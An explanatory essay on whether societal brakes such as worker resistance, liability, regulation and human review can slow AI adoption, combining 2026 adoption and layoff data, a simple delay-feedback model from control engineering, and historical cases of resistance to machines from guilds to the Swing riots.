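# Societal brakes on AI adoption and whether automation removes them

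## What slows AI adoption, and what counts as a brake

AI adoption is the use of artificial intelligence in real work and services. It nearly always trails what AI can do in tests. A hospital that wants a new system has to pay for it, connect it to existing records, train its staff and satisfy its lawyers, and its patients may still object. Part of the lag comes from cost and inconvenience, and part comes from people who resist change, who tend to resist more when it comes quickly or hurts someone. Many forecasts of a gradual, manageable transition to AI depend on that resistance. It may not last, because much of it comes from people acting through jobs that AI could take over.

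Automation means a machine doing a task that a person did before, including checking, managing and deciding. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to tidy a letter has adopted AI. If AI drafts the letter, checks it and decides to send it, the law firm has automated the work, and no person remains in the process who could object.

### How far AI has changed work by December 2026

AI's abilities are no longer in much doubt. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists some recent feats. AI systems have proved that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. They have moved Bun, a 500,000-line software project, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They have also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system,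 and drafted the patches.

Ordinary businesses have moved more slowly. The main official measure in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article on Goldman Sachs's AI Adoption Tracker, puts the latest figure at 25.0% of establishments, with 28.2% expecting to use AI within six months. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) gives a figure of 19.8% for early May. Use is climbing and is now 2.3 points above what firms predicted six months ago.

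Even minimal use counts as a "yes", though. Since November 2025 the survey has asked about AI "in any business function", so a shop that wrote one advertisement with a chatbot counts the same as an insurer that has rebuilt its claims department. The number also depends heavily on how firms are weighted and on whether a survey asks firms or individuals. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts use at 18% of firms around the turn of the year, but 32% when larger employers count for more. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, cites a November 2025 survey in which about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. Some of them presumably work for firms that would answer "no".

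Layoffs are a second way to look at the gap. Employers cited AI for 121,401 job cuts announced from January through October 2026, about 20% of the year's total, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026). Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, gives a similar Challenger total of 214,218 from 2023 through the end of November.

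These counts can be too low or too high. As Lichtenberg points out, they miss hiring freezes, vacancies that firms never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman, which tried to include such effects in its modelling, put AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June. But the counts may also include cuts that executives wanted anyway and justified by citing AI, as the labour researcher Kate Fortmueller told Cameron she suspected. The monthly figures also swing widely, from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October and back up to 20,992 in November. Real displacement is unlikely to vary that much, so the figures probably track company announcements more closely than actual changes in work.

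Unemployment was 4% in November, although payrolls fell by 6,000 when forecasters had expected them to grow by 90,000 (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) puts total announced job cuts through November at 692,510, down 41% from the year before. That fall is weak evidence about AI, since more than half of it came from government, where the previous year's cuts had been exceptional. In a labour force of roughly 170 million, AI has so far caused few measurable job losses. Goldman's economists expect more displacement after 2027 and warn that the full effect may not be visible until a recession.

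### Feedback, brakes and fixed frictions

Feedback is a loop in which the result of a process acts back on the process. The usual example is a thermostat, which switches the heating on when the room cools below the set temperature and off when the room has warmed. This is negative feedback, in which a change sets off a response that opposes it. "Negative" isn't a criticism, since this loop keeps the room comfortable. If the thermostat were wired backwards, so that warmth turned the heating on, the loop would be positive feedback, in which a change sets off a response that enlarges it. The room would heat up until the boiler reached its maximum output.

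AI adoption has both positive and negative feedback loops. In a positive loop, a firm that cuts its costs with AI can undercut its rivals, who then have to adopt AI too. A negative loop starts when a firm's AI injures customers, drawing complaints, lawsuits and bad press that make other firms hesitate to adopt it.

A brake is a negative loop in which society slows AI adoption more when adoption is faster or more harmful. A fixed friction also slows adoption, but it does not respond to speed or harm. For example, an insurer whose policy records are in software from the 1980s must do the same expensive migration before it can install any AI system, careful or reckless, and the migration gets no harder if AI is harming people elsewhere. Lawsuits are a brake because people can sue for damages only after someone has suffered a loss, and more losses bring more suits. An obstacle counts as a brake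 if it would grow were adoption twice as fast or twice as harmful, with all else unchanged. Otherwise, it is a fixed friction.

Fixed frictions delay adoption for everyone, whether or not the delay is needed, and they stop working once someone finds a way around them. A brake can be more useful because it can hold back harmful uses and let the rest through, but it has more ways to fail. Somebody has to notice the harm, care about it and have the power to act, and the response must be strong and prompt enough to steady adoption instead of reacting late and abruptly.

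People often notice the news of a harm rather than the harm itself, and news coverage is a less reliable guide. *Putting on the brakes*, a Brookings commentary from the early years of driverless cars, cites an annual survey by the motoring association AAA. The share of US drivers too afraid to ride in an autonomous vehicle rose from about 60% in 2017 to over 70%, which AAA attributed to publicity about accidents. This response was a brake by the definition above, since it grew with visible harm. But it would have grown just as much if the cars had been safer than human drivers and their crashes had been widely reported.

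Five forces are plausible candidates for brakes on AI:

- Workers' resistance runs from quietly ignoring a new tool to striking over it, and it has a long history, including the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. It should grow as more people see their own jobs at risk.
- Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm that one causes. Firms that fear lawsuits, or whose insurers fear them, hold back from risky uses.
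- Public opposition covers customers who refuse a service and voters who punish its supporters, as many did over data centres in 2026.
- A human bottleneck is a step that people must still do and that limits how fast the whole process can run, such as an engineer's review of code that AI wrote. When more work arrives, the queue gets longer.
- Slow regulation makes firms wait for rules, licences and approvals.

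Some of these count as brakes more clearly than others. Slow regulation is a doubtful case, because a licensing office that takes nine months over every application, harmless or dangerous, is a fixed friction. Regulation becomes a brake only when regulators tighten the rules or slow approvals in response to something going wrong. Human bottlenecks respond to speed, but they respond little to harm unless the reviewers can refuse the work.

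Shortages of chips and electricity also slow AI, and they get worse as adoption speeds up, because heavy demand raises prices and lengthens waiting lists. But they hold back a cancer-screening program as much as a tool for committing fraud, and they ease when somebody builds more supply, whatever AI has done in the meantime. These are physical and economic limits, and they count as social responses only where people create them on purpose, for instance by refusing planning permission.

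Slowing AI also does harm, because many of the same frictions delay its benefits. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) uses the example of medical imaging. AI reads scans more accurately than most radiologists, but a hospital that wants to use it must deal with device regulation, malpractice law, insurers' reimbursement codes and state credentialing boards. Each year of delay leaves tumours undetected that AI would have caught. Air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, is an even clearer case, because the delay there protects hardly anyone. The harm a friction does therefore depends a good deal on whether it slows harmful uses more than helpful ones, and fixed frictions apply to both alike.

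### Decades, or much less

The best-known case for a slow transition is by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025 and restated its thesis in a guide that September. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread over decades, as electricity and other powerful general-purpose technologies did, a process they call diffusion. They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies build products on it, individuals and firms learn to use the products, and organisations, laws and norms change to fit. Each stage has its own speed limit. Individual habits change slowly but fairly predictably, whereas the last stage often requires many parties to act together and can stall for a very long time.

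Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing the deployment of AI with its diffusion, meaning how widely people use it. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people at once, but almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis went from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor credit malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation with limiting riskier medical uses.

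Striking new AI abilities therefore do not by themselves refute their forecast, as they said in advance. The forecast assumes that the limits lie outside the AI system, in institutions and in other people, where a better design cannot remove them. It does not require AI progress to stall. For the same reason, they doubt that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, would lead to superintelligence. They concede in a footnote that "our whole thesis might be wrong", and that this is more likely if such self-improvement arrives.

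The rival expectation is that automation will remove the frictions on which this forecast relies. AI Frontiers argues that electrification took about 40 years and computerisation about 20, but neither technology could fill in the compliance forms needed for its own adoption, and AI may be able to. Genewein and colleagues add that tasks that still require people become economic bottlenecks, and the more expensive a bottleneck is, the greater the pressure to automate it. That would create positive feedback where the slow forecast expects resistance.

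The two sides can agree that the limits are external and still disagree about whether people can use AI to remove them. The answer probably differs from one limit to another. Some frictions consist of labour, such as paperwork, staff training and migration off old software. The rival camp has a strong case that AI can remove these, and the conversion of Bun is a small example of AI clearing away the kind of technical obstacle that used to take teams of programmers a very long time. Other frictions consist of somebody's authority or consent. AI can prepare a flawless application to a medical board in an afternoon, but the board will still meet once a month unless it decides to hand its own work to AI too. If this distinction holds, many fixed frictions will go early, and the pace of adoption will depend increasingly on the brakes.

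In 2026, Era Dabla-Norris and the economist Anton Korinek drew up two scenarios for the Peterson Institute for International Economics. In one, which they call a "runaway scenario", AI displaces workers on a wide scale. In the other, as Cameron describes it, "regulatory friction" and "public skepticism" stop AI from spreading everywhere and keep the effects on the labour market "manageable". Both forces that separate the two scenarios are social, and at least one, public scepticism, is a brake in the strict sense. Anyone who plans for the manageable scenario is assuming that these forces will still work when AI can do far more than it does today.

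The adoption figures for 2026 cannot settle that bet, because both camps expect a gradual start. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects for this reason to their inference that AI is a normal technology because its early impacts are slow. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* goes further and treats the two forecasts as successive phases of one transition, in which a period resembling past waves of automation is followed by a wholesale restructuring.

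A more telling sign would be faster growth in AI use outside technology and finance, in industries constrained by regulation, licensing and liability. The U.S. Census Bureau's data showed little of this up to May, with use roughly flat within many sectors. November's layoffs may signal a change. The employers citing AI that month included insurers and consumer goods makers as well as technology companies, as Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm noted in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). They tied it to long-term plans for how they organise work. Insurers, who answer to regulators in every US state, announced 5,711 job cuts for all reasons, their highest monthly total on record.

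## Measuring a brake: strength, delay and ceiling

A brake that works today can fail when AI adoption speeds up, even if nobody weakens it. Whether it does depends largely on its strength, delay and ceiling. Strength is how much the brake slows adoption for a given amount of excess speed or harm. Delay is the time between the start of a problem and the brake taking effect. Ceiling is the most the brake can slow adoption, however bad the problem becomes. Control engineers, who design autopilots and reactor controls, study these as gain, delay and saturation, and some of their results apply to societal brakes.

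### Five questions to ask of any brake

1. What does the brake sense? It might respond to injuries, layoffs, news stories or the length of a queue. If the signal misses the harm, the brake stays off.
2. Who acts on it? Somebody has to refuse, sue, vote, inspect or forbid.
3. Does that actor's power depend on people being needed for the work? A strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the strikers. A voter has the same one vote whether or not anyone needs her labour.
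4. How long is the delay? The clock starts when the problem starts, so it includes the time before anyone notices.
5. What is the ceiling? A court can hear only so many cases a year, and a customer can do no more than leave.

An insurer might use AI to assess claims but require a human adjuster to sign each decision. The adjusters are the sensor, because they see the files and can spot bad decisions, and the actor, because they can refuse to sign. The delay is a few days, and the ceiling is high because together they could stop every claim. This is an excellent brake by four of the five questions, but the adjusters' power depends entirely on the signature rule. If the insurer drops that rule, it loses both the sensor and the actor at once.

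There is no separate question about strength because strength is hard to observe directly. Strength depends on how much of the harm the signal captures and how forcefully the actor can respond.

### How late is too late

A small model shows how strength and delay interact. Let x be the amount of AI deployment beyond what society can supervise. Supervision can expand too, though perhaps only up to some maximum rate, and x grows when deployment outpaces it. Suppose that x, left alone, grows in proportion to its own size at rate a, as it might if every firm that adopts AI pushes its rivals to follow. A brake of strength k pushes x back down, but it responds to the excess as it stood some time T ago:

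dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − T)

The left-hand side is how fast the excess is changing. A strength of 1 per year means the brake removes deployment, or brings it under supervision, at a yearly rate equal to the last observed excess.

With no delay, the equation becomes dx/dt = (a − k)·x, so the excess shrinks whenever k is larger than a, and a stronger brake is always better.

Delay changes this. If the excess is changing slowly, its old value is roughly its present value minus the change since then, so x(t − T) ≈ x(t) − T·dx/dt. Putting this into the equation and collecting terms gives

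(1 − k·T)·dx/dt = −(k − a)·x

For the excess to shrink, the strength k must still be larger than a, but k·T must also be smaller than 1. So k has to lie between a and 1/T, which is possible only if a·T is less than 1.

This shortcut gets the limit on the delay right, but it understates how strong the brake may be, because x does not always change slowly. The exact calculation looks for solutions of the form e^(λt), which grow or shrink according to λ, and so requires λ = a − k·e^(−λT). At the edge of stability the excess swings up and down for ever without growing or shrinking. If ω is the speed of that swing, the requirement splits into two conditions, k·cos(ωT) = a and k·sin(ωT) = ω. Dividing the second by the first gives

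tan(ωT)/(ωT) = 1/(a·T)

For any angle between zero and 90 degrees, the left-hand side is larger than 1. The equation therefore has a solution in that range only if a·T is below 1, and that solution gives the greatest workable strength. When a·T is 1 or more, no strength works.

Doubling times make the condition easier to use. A quantity growing at rate a doubles in 0.693/a, so the delay must be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times. If the excess doubles every 12 months, the longest tolerable delay is about 17 months. If it doubles every 4 months, the limit is under 6 months, which is less time than many public consultations take, let alone legislation.

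A delay that is within the limit but close to it leaves little room for error in the brake's strength. With a 12-month doubling time and a 12-month delay, the strength must lie between about 0.69 and 1.16 per year. A brake weaker than 0.69 never catches up with the growth. Cutting the delay to 6 months widens the range to between about 0.69 and 2.7, so the brake may still work if people misjudge the right strength by a factor of two or three.

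A stronger brake stops a problem sooner, but if it acts late, too much strength makes it overshoot. Suppose the excess starts at 1 and doubles yearly, and the brake acts 12 months late with a strength of 2. The excess reaches 2 before the brake begins to act, then falls to zero by the end of the second year. Because the brake is still responding to the previous year's excess, it drives the excess down to −4 by the end of the third. A negative excess means that society has less AI in use than it could safely supervise. Hospitals, for example, might switch off tools that were helping patients. The brake then eases off, again a year late, and by the sixth year the excess has climbed to about 11. With a strength of 1, the excess peaks at 2.1, dips to −1.4, rises to only 0.9 and gradually dies away.

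### What a better response can achieve

*Stability, Delays and Multiple Characteristic Roots in Dynamical Systems* (Niculescu, Boussaada and colleagues, 2021) traces work on the equation's stability charts, which map the workable combinations of parameters, back to 1950. It also confirms that a stable system of this type remains stable if the delay is sufficiently small.

A brake can respond to the trend in the excess as well as its level, pushing harder when the excess is rising quickly and letting go when it is already falling. Engineers call this derivative action. *Classical Stability Margins by PID Control* (2023) finds that, for the simplest unstable systems, adding a response to the trend doubles the phase margin, which is how far out of step a response can fall before it stops working. It finds no improvement from adding a response to the accumulated excess (integral action).

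The same doubling holds for delay. Middleton and Miller proved in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* (2007) that if a system has a steady tendency to grow, no fixed linear rule, however elaborate, can tolerate more than a certain delay. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist restate the result in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018). For a single growth rate a, the limit is 2/a, or about 2.9 doubling times, which is exactly twice the delay that a response to the level alone can tolerate.

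Few designers would want to work near either limit. Middleton and Miller warn that the rule they use to approach their limit may be too fragile for practical use. Åström's lecture notes, *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020), give a measure of this fragility. Whatever the controller, an unstable system with a delay amplifies some disturbances by a factor of at least e^(a·T). For a 12-month doubling time and a 12-month delay, that minimum is 2. To keep the amplification tolerable, Åström's worked example holds a·T below 0.33, which limits the delay to less than half a doubling time.

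| Doubling time of the excess | Longest delay, responding to the level only | Longest delay, responding to the trend as well | Delay that meets Åström's 0.33 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 17.3 months | 34.6 months | 5.7 months |
| 6 months | 8.7 months | 17.3 months | 2.9 months |
| 4 months | 5.8 months | 11.5 months | 1.9 months |

Following a trend also requires good data. Trends are noisier than levels, and Åström lists feeding measurement noise into the system as one of the drawbacks of feedback. The monthly count of job cuts that US employers blame on AI is erratic, and a brake tied to its trend would have released in October 2026 and engaged hard a month later.

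*Respect the Unstable* (Stein 2003), a lecture first given in 1989, describes how experts can overlook such limits. The X-29 was an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, so unstable at low speeds that flying it by hand would have been like balancing a one-foot stick. Several teams used the most advanced design methods of the time to search for a controller that met the usual military safety margin of 45 degrees. None succeeded. A short calculation from the aircraft's instability and the speed of its hardware would have shown that the maximum was about 35 degrees. The X-29 flew only because it was exempted from the standard, and it completed 374 flights without incident. The teams had treated a limit set by the aircraft as a weakness in their designs, and people who try to fix a slow brake by writing a cleverer rule risk the same mistake.

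### What a ceiling does

So far we have assumed that the brake can push as hard as the equation requires, but every real brake has a maximum force. Stein stresses in his lecture that, with such a limit, control can make an unstable system only locally stable, meaning that it recovers from small upsets but runs away after large ones.

An excess of size x grows by a·x a year, so a brake that can remove at most F a year cannot contain an excess larger than F/a. If the brake can remove 100 systems a year, it can contain an excess of up to about 144 systems when the doubling time is 12 months, but only 48 when it is 4 months. Delay lowers these limits because the excess keeps growing before the brake starts. During a 12-month delay, the excess doubles once in the first case and three times in the second. It must therefore start below 72 systems in the first case and below 6 in the second, so tripling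 the growth rate cuts the largest manageable excess to a twelfth.

A ceiling can limit speed as well as force. The Swedish Gripen fighter, another deliberately unstable aircraft, crashed on landing in 1989 during an early test flight. Its control surfaces had a maximum speed, and when the controller commanded faster movement, the aircraft began to oscillate. Engineers redesigned the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed for similar reasons in 1993. Stein shows in simulations that an X-29 with such a limit handles small commands well but goes out of control when a command is slightly larger. A brake's good record on small problems is therefore weak evidence about how it will handle large ones.

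Stein's main example is the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. At low power the reactor had a positive feedback loop, in which more steam in its tubes strengthened the reaction and so made more steam. The operating rules therefore banned sustained running below 700 megawatts of heat, but on the night of the accident the operators were running it at 200. To keep it going they had withdrawn all but six to eight control rods, although the rules required at least 30, and they had twice switched off automatic shutdown circuits. When steam began to build up, the power controller drove in all its available rods at full speed, which Stein calls "too little control authority, applied too slowly". His estimate of the growth rate implies that power was doubling in less than half a second. It reached perhaps 100 times the reactor's rated output.

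The accident combined a disabled sensor, a low ceiling and a response too slow to keep up with the growth. Stein also blames the designers, who wrote a rule against low-power running but built no equipment to enforce it. Social brakes often have the same weakness. A rule requiring human review of AI decisions does little if the firm can bypass the reviewer whenever the queue gets long.

### When the people being restrained react

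The equation uses a single number to represent everyone who deploys AI, but real firms watch the regulator and adjust. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) studies this kind of adjustment when the regulator reacts late. Each member of a population chooses between conforming and "radical" behaviour, which offers a greater reward but risks punishment. An institution punishes more often when it sees more radical behaviour, but its information is out of date.

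Without delay, the population settles at a share of radicals at which the risk of punishment just cancels the benefit. Itkin shows that this balance breaks down when the delay exceeds

π / (2·C·r·(1 − r)·p′)

Here C is the cost of being punished, r is the share of radicals at the balance point, and p′ is how steeply the probability of punishment rises there. Everything after the 2 is the strength of the response, so a harsher or more sudden punishment leaves less time to deliver it. The formula matches the exact condition for the earlier equation with the growth rate a set to zero. In Itkin's model, a gentle enough response can therefore cope with any delay, whereas a growing problem requires a minimum strength. His advice that institutions should prefer gradual responses to sharp thresholds is sound for a steady problem, but a gradual response may be too weak for one that doubles every few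 months.

Itkin then simulated 240 agents in a network of six communities, with 50 runs of 500 steps for each setting. He compared three kinds of agent:

- Fixed agents acted at random with set probabilities, whatever the institution did. None of their runs ended in what Itkin calls runaway, at any delay. This was almost guaranteed, since they did not respond to punishment at all.
- Reactive agents became more radical as soon as the alarm looked low, with no memory of past punishment. They were stable in every run without delay. Runaway occurred in 80% of runs at a delay of 4 steps, and in 96% at delays of 8 steps or more.
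- Learning agents kept a running estimate of what each action had earned them, so past punishments continued to count. Their runaway rate rose from 10% with no delay to 66% at 20 steps.

Itkin counts a run as "runaway" if the share of radicals rose above 40% at any point in its second half. The term is misleading, because the average share over that half never exceeded 30% in any such run. These were large but bounded swings between permissiveness and crackdown. The percentage of runs counted as runaway also depends on the threshold. For reactive agents at a delay of 20 steps, it is 100% with a threshold of 30% and 64% with a threshold of 50%, although the ranking of the three kinds of agent stays the same.

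Itkin calls his equations "a caricature, not a forecast", and he cites earlier work on a different class of models in which delay does not cause this damage. The steps in his model do not correspond to months. The useful finding is that the reactive agents cause the swings. Firms behave like these agents when they expand whenever enforcement looks lax and forget the last crackdown once it has passed. A firm that still remembers an old fine helps to steady the system, which is one reason to keep penalties on record after the problem is over.

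Itkin let the regulator learn how hard to punish, but it still worked from the same outdated information. Runaway fell from 32% of runs to 20%, a difference that could be due to chance, and milder oscillations became more common.

### How automation changes a brake

Automation can make a brake fail by speeding up the growth it has to oppose. AI that migrates old software and fills in compliance forms removes fixed frictions, so the excess doubles sooner. A brake with a 12-month delay may just contain an excess that doubles every 12 months. If the doubling time falls to 4 months, a·T (the growth rate times the delay) rises from 0.69 to 2.08, and no brake with that delay can contain the excess, however strong it is, even though the same people are acting on the same evidence.

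Automation can also remove the people who notice harm. Many harms come to light because a worker notices something odd, as when a claims clerk sees the same strange refusal three times in a morning. When AI does the clerk's job, the harm may surface only through customers' complaints, which are fewer and come later, so the brake becomes both weaker and slower. If the brake's strength drops below the growth rate, the excess keeps growing even if the remaining complaints get an instant response.

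Finally, automation can lower the ceiling. Where a brake's force comes from people withholding their work, it shrinks as the work needs fewer people. Faster growth lowers the ceiling further, because the largest excess a brake can hold is F/a, the force divided by the growth rate. If the force halves and the growth rate triples, that excess falls to a sixth of its previous value.

But automation can shorten the delay. AI can read thousands of incident reports overnight, spot a pattern and draft the inspector's order. Åström's stick-balancing example shows how much a shorter delay can matter. A person, whose nerves take about 0.07 seconds to respond, can reliably balance a stick only if it is longer than about half a metre. A camera-based machine with a delay of 0.02 seconds can balance a 4-centimetre stick, which topples far more quickly.

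A shorter delay, however, only partly offsets faster growth. If the growth rate triples, cutting the delay to a third restores a·T to its earlier value, but the brake must also be three times as strong, and its ceiling three times as high, to have the same effect. An inspector who reads incident reports faster does not gain the power to close more sites. AI can also shorten only the parts of the delay that consist of labour, not the wait for a board's monthly meeting.

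Relying on AI to run the brake creates a risk of shared errors. If one AI model handles the claims and a copy of it audits them, the audit may miss the errors that matter most. Aircraft designers face a similar problem when they install several computers so that the others can outvote a faulty one. This fails when all the computers share a design error, which Stein calls a generic fault, because they all give the same wrong answer. The Airbus A320 therefore used two brands of processor, with software written by separate teams in different programming languages.

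### Limits of the model

Unlike a thermostat, which has a set temperature, society has no agreed level of AI deployment at which x is zero. A trade union and a software company would choose very different levels, and each would see the other's as an overshoot. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a similar quantity, the gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them. They concede that neither has an agreed measure, and treat the gap as "conceptual shorthand".

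The equation also leaves out anticipation. A firm may shelve a risky product because it expects to be sued, long before anyone is hurt, which makes the brake's effective delay zero or even negative. Anticipation can also speed up adoption, as when companies rush to deploy before a ban takes effect. In either case the mathematical limits are a looser guide, because they apply only to rules that stay fixed. Middleton and Miller point out that a rule that varies over time can in principle tolerate any delay. People change their rules constantly, but seldom with the careful timing the mathematics requires.

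The model is also unrealistically symmetric. When x goes negative, the brake reverses and pushes deployment back up, but legislatures rarely repeal a law as quickly as they passed it. In practice, a response that is too strong and too late might therefore cause one long period of needless restriction rather than repeated swings. Growth also can't stay exponential, because any use of AI eventually runs out of new users, so the model fits the early and middle part of a boom best.

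Nobody has measured a, k or T for AI as a whole. Adoption statistics are a poor substitute for the growth rate, because the excess can grow much faster than the total. The Census Bureau's measure of AI use by US businesses rose from 19.8% in early May 2026 to 25.0% in the latest figures. At that pace, it would double in roughly a year and a half. But if society could properly supervise use by, say, 18% of businesses, the excess rose from 1.8 to 7 percentage points, doubling about twice in the same period. These quantities are easier to estimate for a single kind of harm. Someone studying fraud with cloned voices, for example, could estimate how quickly cases are doubling and how many months passed between the first case and the first effective countermeasure. If that delay is longer than about one and a half doubling times, making the same response harsher will not bring the problem under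 control.

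## Checking the historical record: when resistance to machines worked

Resistance to machines has sometimes held for centuries and sometimes collapsed within a few years. How long it lasted depended more on where the workers' power came from and which side the government took than on how angry the workers were.

### Craft guilds

A craft guild was an association of people in one trade, usually in one town, with legal power over who could practise it and how. In 1561 a Nuremberg coppersmith invented an improved lathe. Influenced by the metal turners' guild, the city council made him promise not to sell it outside his craft, then threatened to imprison anyone who sold one. *Technological Inertia in Economic History* (Mokyr, 1992) describes this case and another in Basel, where the master printers took legal action in 1772 to stop Wilhelm Haas from building a heavier press with metal parts.

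Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, sorts the guilds' rules into those on prices, procedures and participation. Fixed prices stopped an inventor from underselling his rivals. He could still have kept the savings from a cheaper method, so guilds also prescribed the method. They limited entry and required long apprenticeships, so newcomers learned the old methods before they could try others. Mokyr thinks these limits on participation were perhaps the most effective in the long run.

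The guilds drew their power from the law. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie, 2014) describes a bargain in which political elites granted guilds exclusive privileges in return for a share of the monopoly profits. A guild member kept his power even when a machine could do his work, because the law still stopped outsiders from using the machine. This made the rules durable, but they were poor brakes because they protected members' incomes whether or not an invention harmed anyone else.

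The economists Klaus Desmet and Stephen Parente, writing for VoxEU, argue that market size explains the rise and fall of guilds. In a small market, a new machine cannot earn back its fixed cost, so workers have no reason to organise against it. In a medium-sized market, the machine is profitable, but not enough to cover the cost of overcoming resistance, so guilds block it. In a large market, profits are big enough for firms to defeat the guild or win over the government. Data on 55 Italian cities from the fourteenth to the nineteenth century fit this pattern, since guilds were less common in both the smallest and the largest cities.

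Many economic historians instead credit the Enlightenment for spreading the idea that innovation could benefit everyone. Desmet and Parente reply that even where governments abolished guilds by decree, they may have done so because people who wanted the machines were gaining influence. Comparing cities by size can't show which explanation is right, because big cities had both new ideas and big markets.

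Desmet, Greif and Parente (2018), in *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions*, later emphasized competition between the places that guilds controlled, rather than market size. A guild's authority ended at a boundary, so if producers beyond it adopted a cheaper method and sold into the same market, the guild's own members lost customers by keeping to its ban. For example, the textile trade in Lille, in northern France, relaxed its training rules in the late seventeenth century when it faced competition from rural Flemish weavers who had no guild.

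### The Luddites

The Luddites had no such legal protection, and their protests began after Parliament had removed much of their remaining protection. In 1809 it repealed old apprenticeship rules in the woollen trades and a 1551 law against gig mills, machines that raised the nap on cloth. Mokyr notes that the authorities had enforced the gig-mill ban until the late eighteenth century.

The movement started in 1811 among the stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire, whose frames were a technology some two centuries old. Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* describes how knitters first removed essential wires from the frames and held them in churches to press for fair piece rates, properly apprenticed workers and payment in cash instead of goods. When employers refused, the knitters began smashing frames. At Bulwell in November they destroyed the wide frames, on which employers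 could use cheaper female labour, and left the standard ones alone. In Yorkshire the main targets were shearing frames, which replaced skilled cloth finishers. In Lancashire, workers attacked power looms amid food riots and radical politics.

Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called the older form of machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". In an 1814 letter, Nottingham's town clerk explained the logic. One firm employed mainly men who owned their looms, so they could hurt it by withdrawing their work. Most firms controlled their knitters by renting them machines. Against those employers, the clerk thought, smashing the machines was probably more effective. Machine-breaking could also stop production when strikers had no funds and other workers were willing to replace them.

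*Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (Horn, 2005) reports that the Luddites destroyed about 1,000 of 25,000 frames in the Midlands. It puts the damage from the first outbreaks in all three regions at perhaps £100,000. The government sent 12,000 troops in 1812, more than Wellington had taken to fight in Portugal and Spain in 1808. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and courts hanged more than thirty Luddites in 1812 and 1813. Smaller waves of attacks continued through 1816 and into early 1817.

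British governments had not always taken the employers' side. During the weavers' riots of 1726 and 1727, ministers complained that employers were provoking the men, and Parliament approved a collective agreement that gave the weavers most of what they wanted. Hobsbawm attributes the later shift towards employers to the manufacturers' growing political influence. Mokyr argues that Britain led the Industrial Revolution partly because its government consistently backed innovators despite widespread resistance. Horn compares Britain with France, where machine-breaking accompanied the Revolution of 1789 and the fear of revolt discouraged entrepreneurs from mechanising. English ministers faced no such revolution, so they could use more force to support innovators.

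Some earlier attacks had delayed mechanisation. Riots in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 delayed widespread use of the spinning jenny there until the late 1780s, and the Wiltshire cloth workers' campaign of 1802 kept new finishing machines out of most local mills for several years. But the West of England's cloth industry lost ground to regions that mechanised, so the workers who resisted most successfully were protecting jobs in a declining trade.

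Resistance also tended to come too late. Hobsbawm notes that employers usually installed machines in good times, when displaced workers could find other jobs and few people objected. By the time a slump turned unease into anger, new workers were already running the machines. The displaced workers could still wreck the machines, but they could no longer stop production by refusing to work. In the terms used for other brakes, the workers sensed hardship, which lagged well behind adoption.

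### The Swing riots

The best statistical evidence that machines caused unrest comes from English farming. Threshing separates grain from its husk. Labourers had traditionally done it by hand in winter, and it provided up to half their income for the season. A horse-powered threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began breaking the machines, and the unrest grew into more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. Rioters signed threatening letters with the name of an imaginary leader, "Captain Swing".

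Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, measured the connection between threshing machines and riots across 9,674 parishes. They found records of machines in farm advertisements and manufacturers' customer lists, drawn from 118,758 issues of regional newspapers, and in agricultural surveys. The probability of a riot was 13.6% in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1% in those with one.

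Those figures alone do not show that machines caused riots. Farmers who expected trouble might have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect, or some other local condition might have encouraged both. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrument, a factor that affects the number of machines but is unlikely to affect riots in any other way. Early machines were profitable only for threshing wheat, which was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay soils. Parishes with entirely heavy soil had about half as many machines as those with no heavy soil, and fewer riots. Before 1830, when machines were rarer, soil had made no significant difference to unrest.

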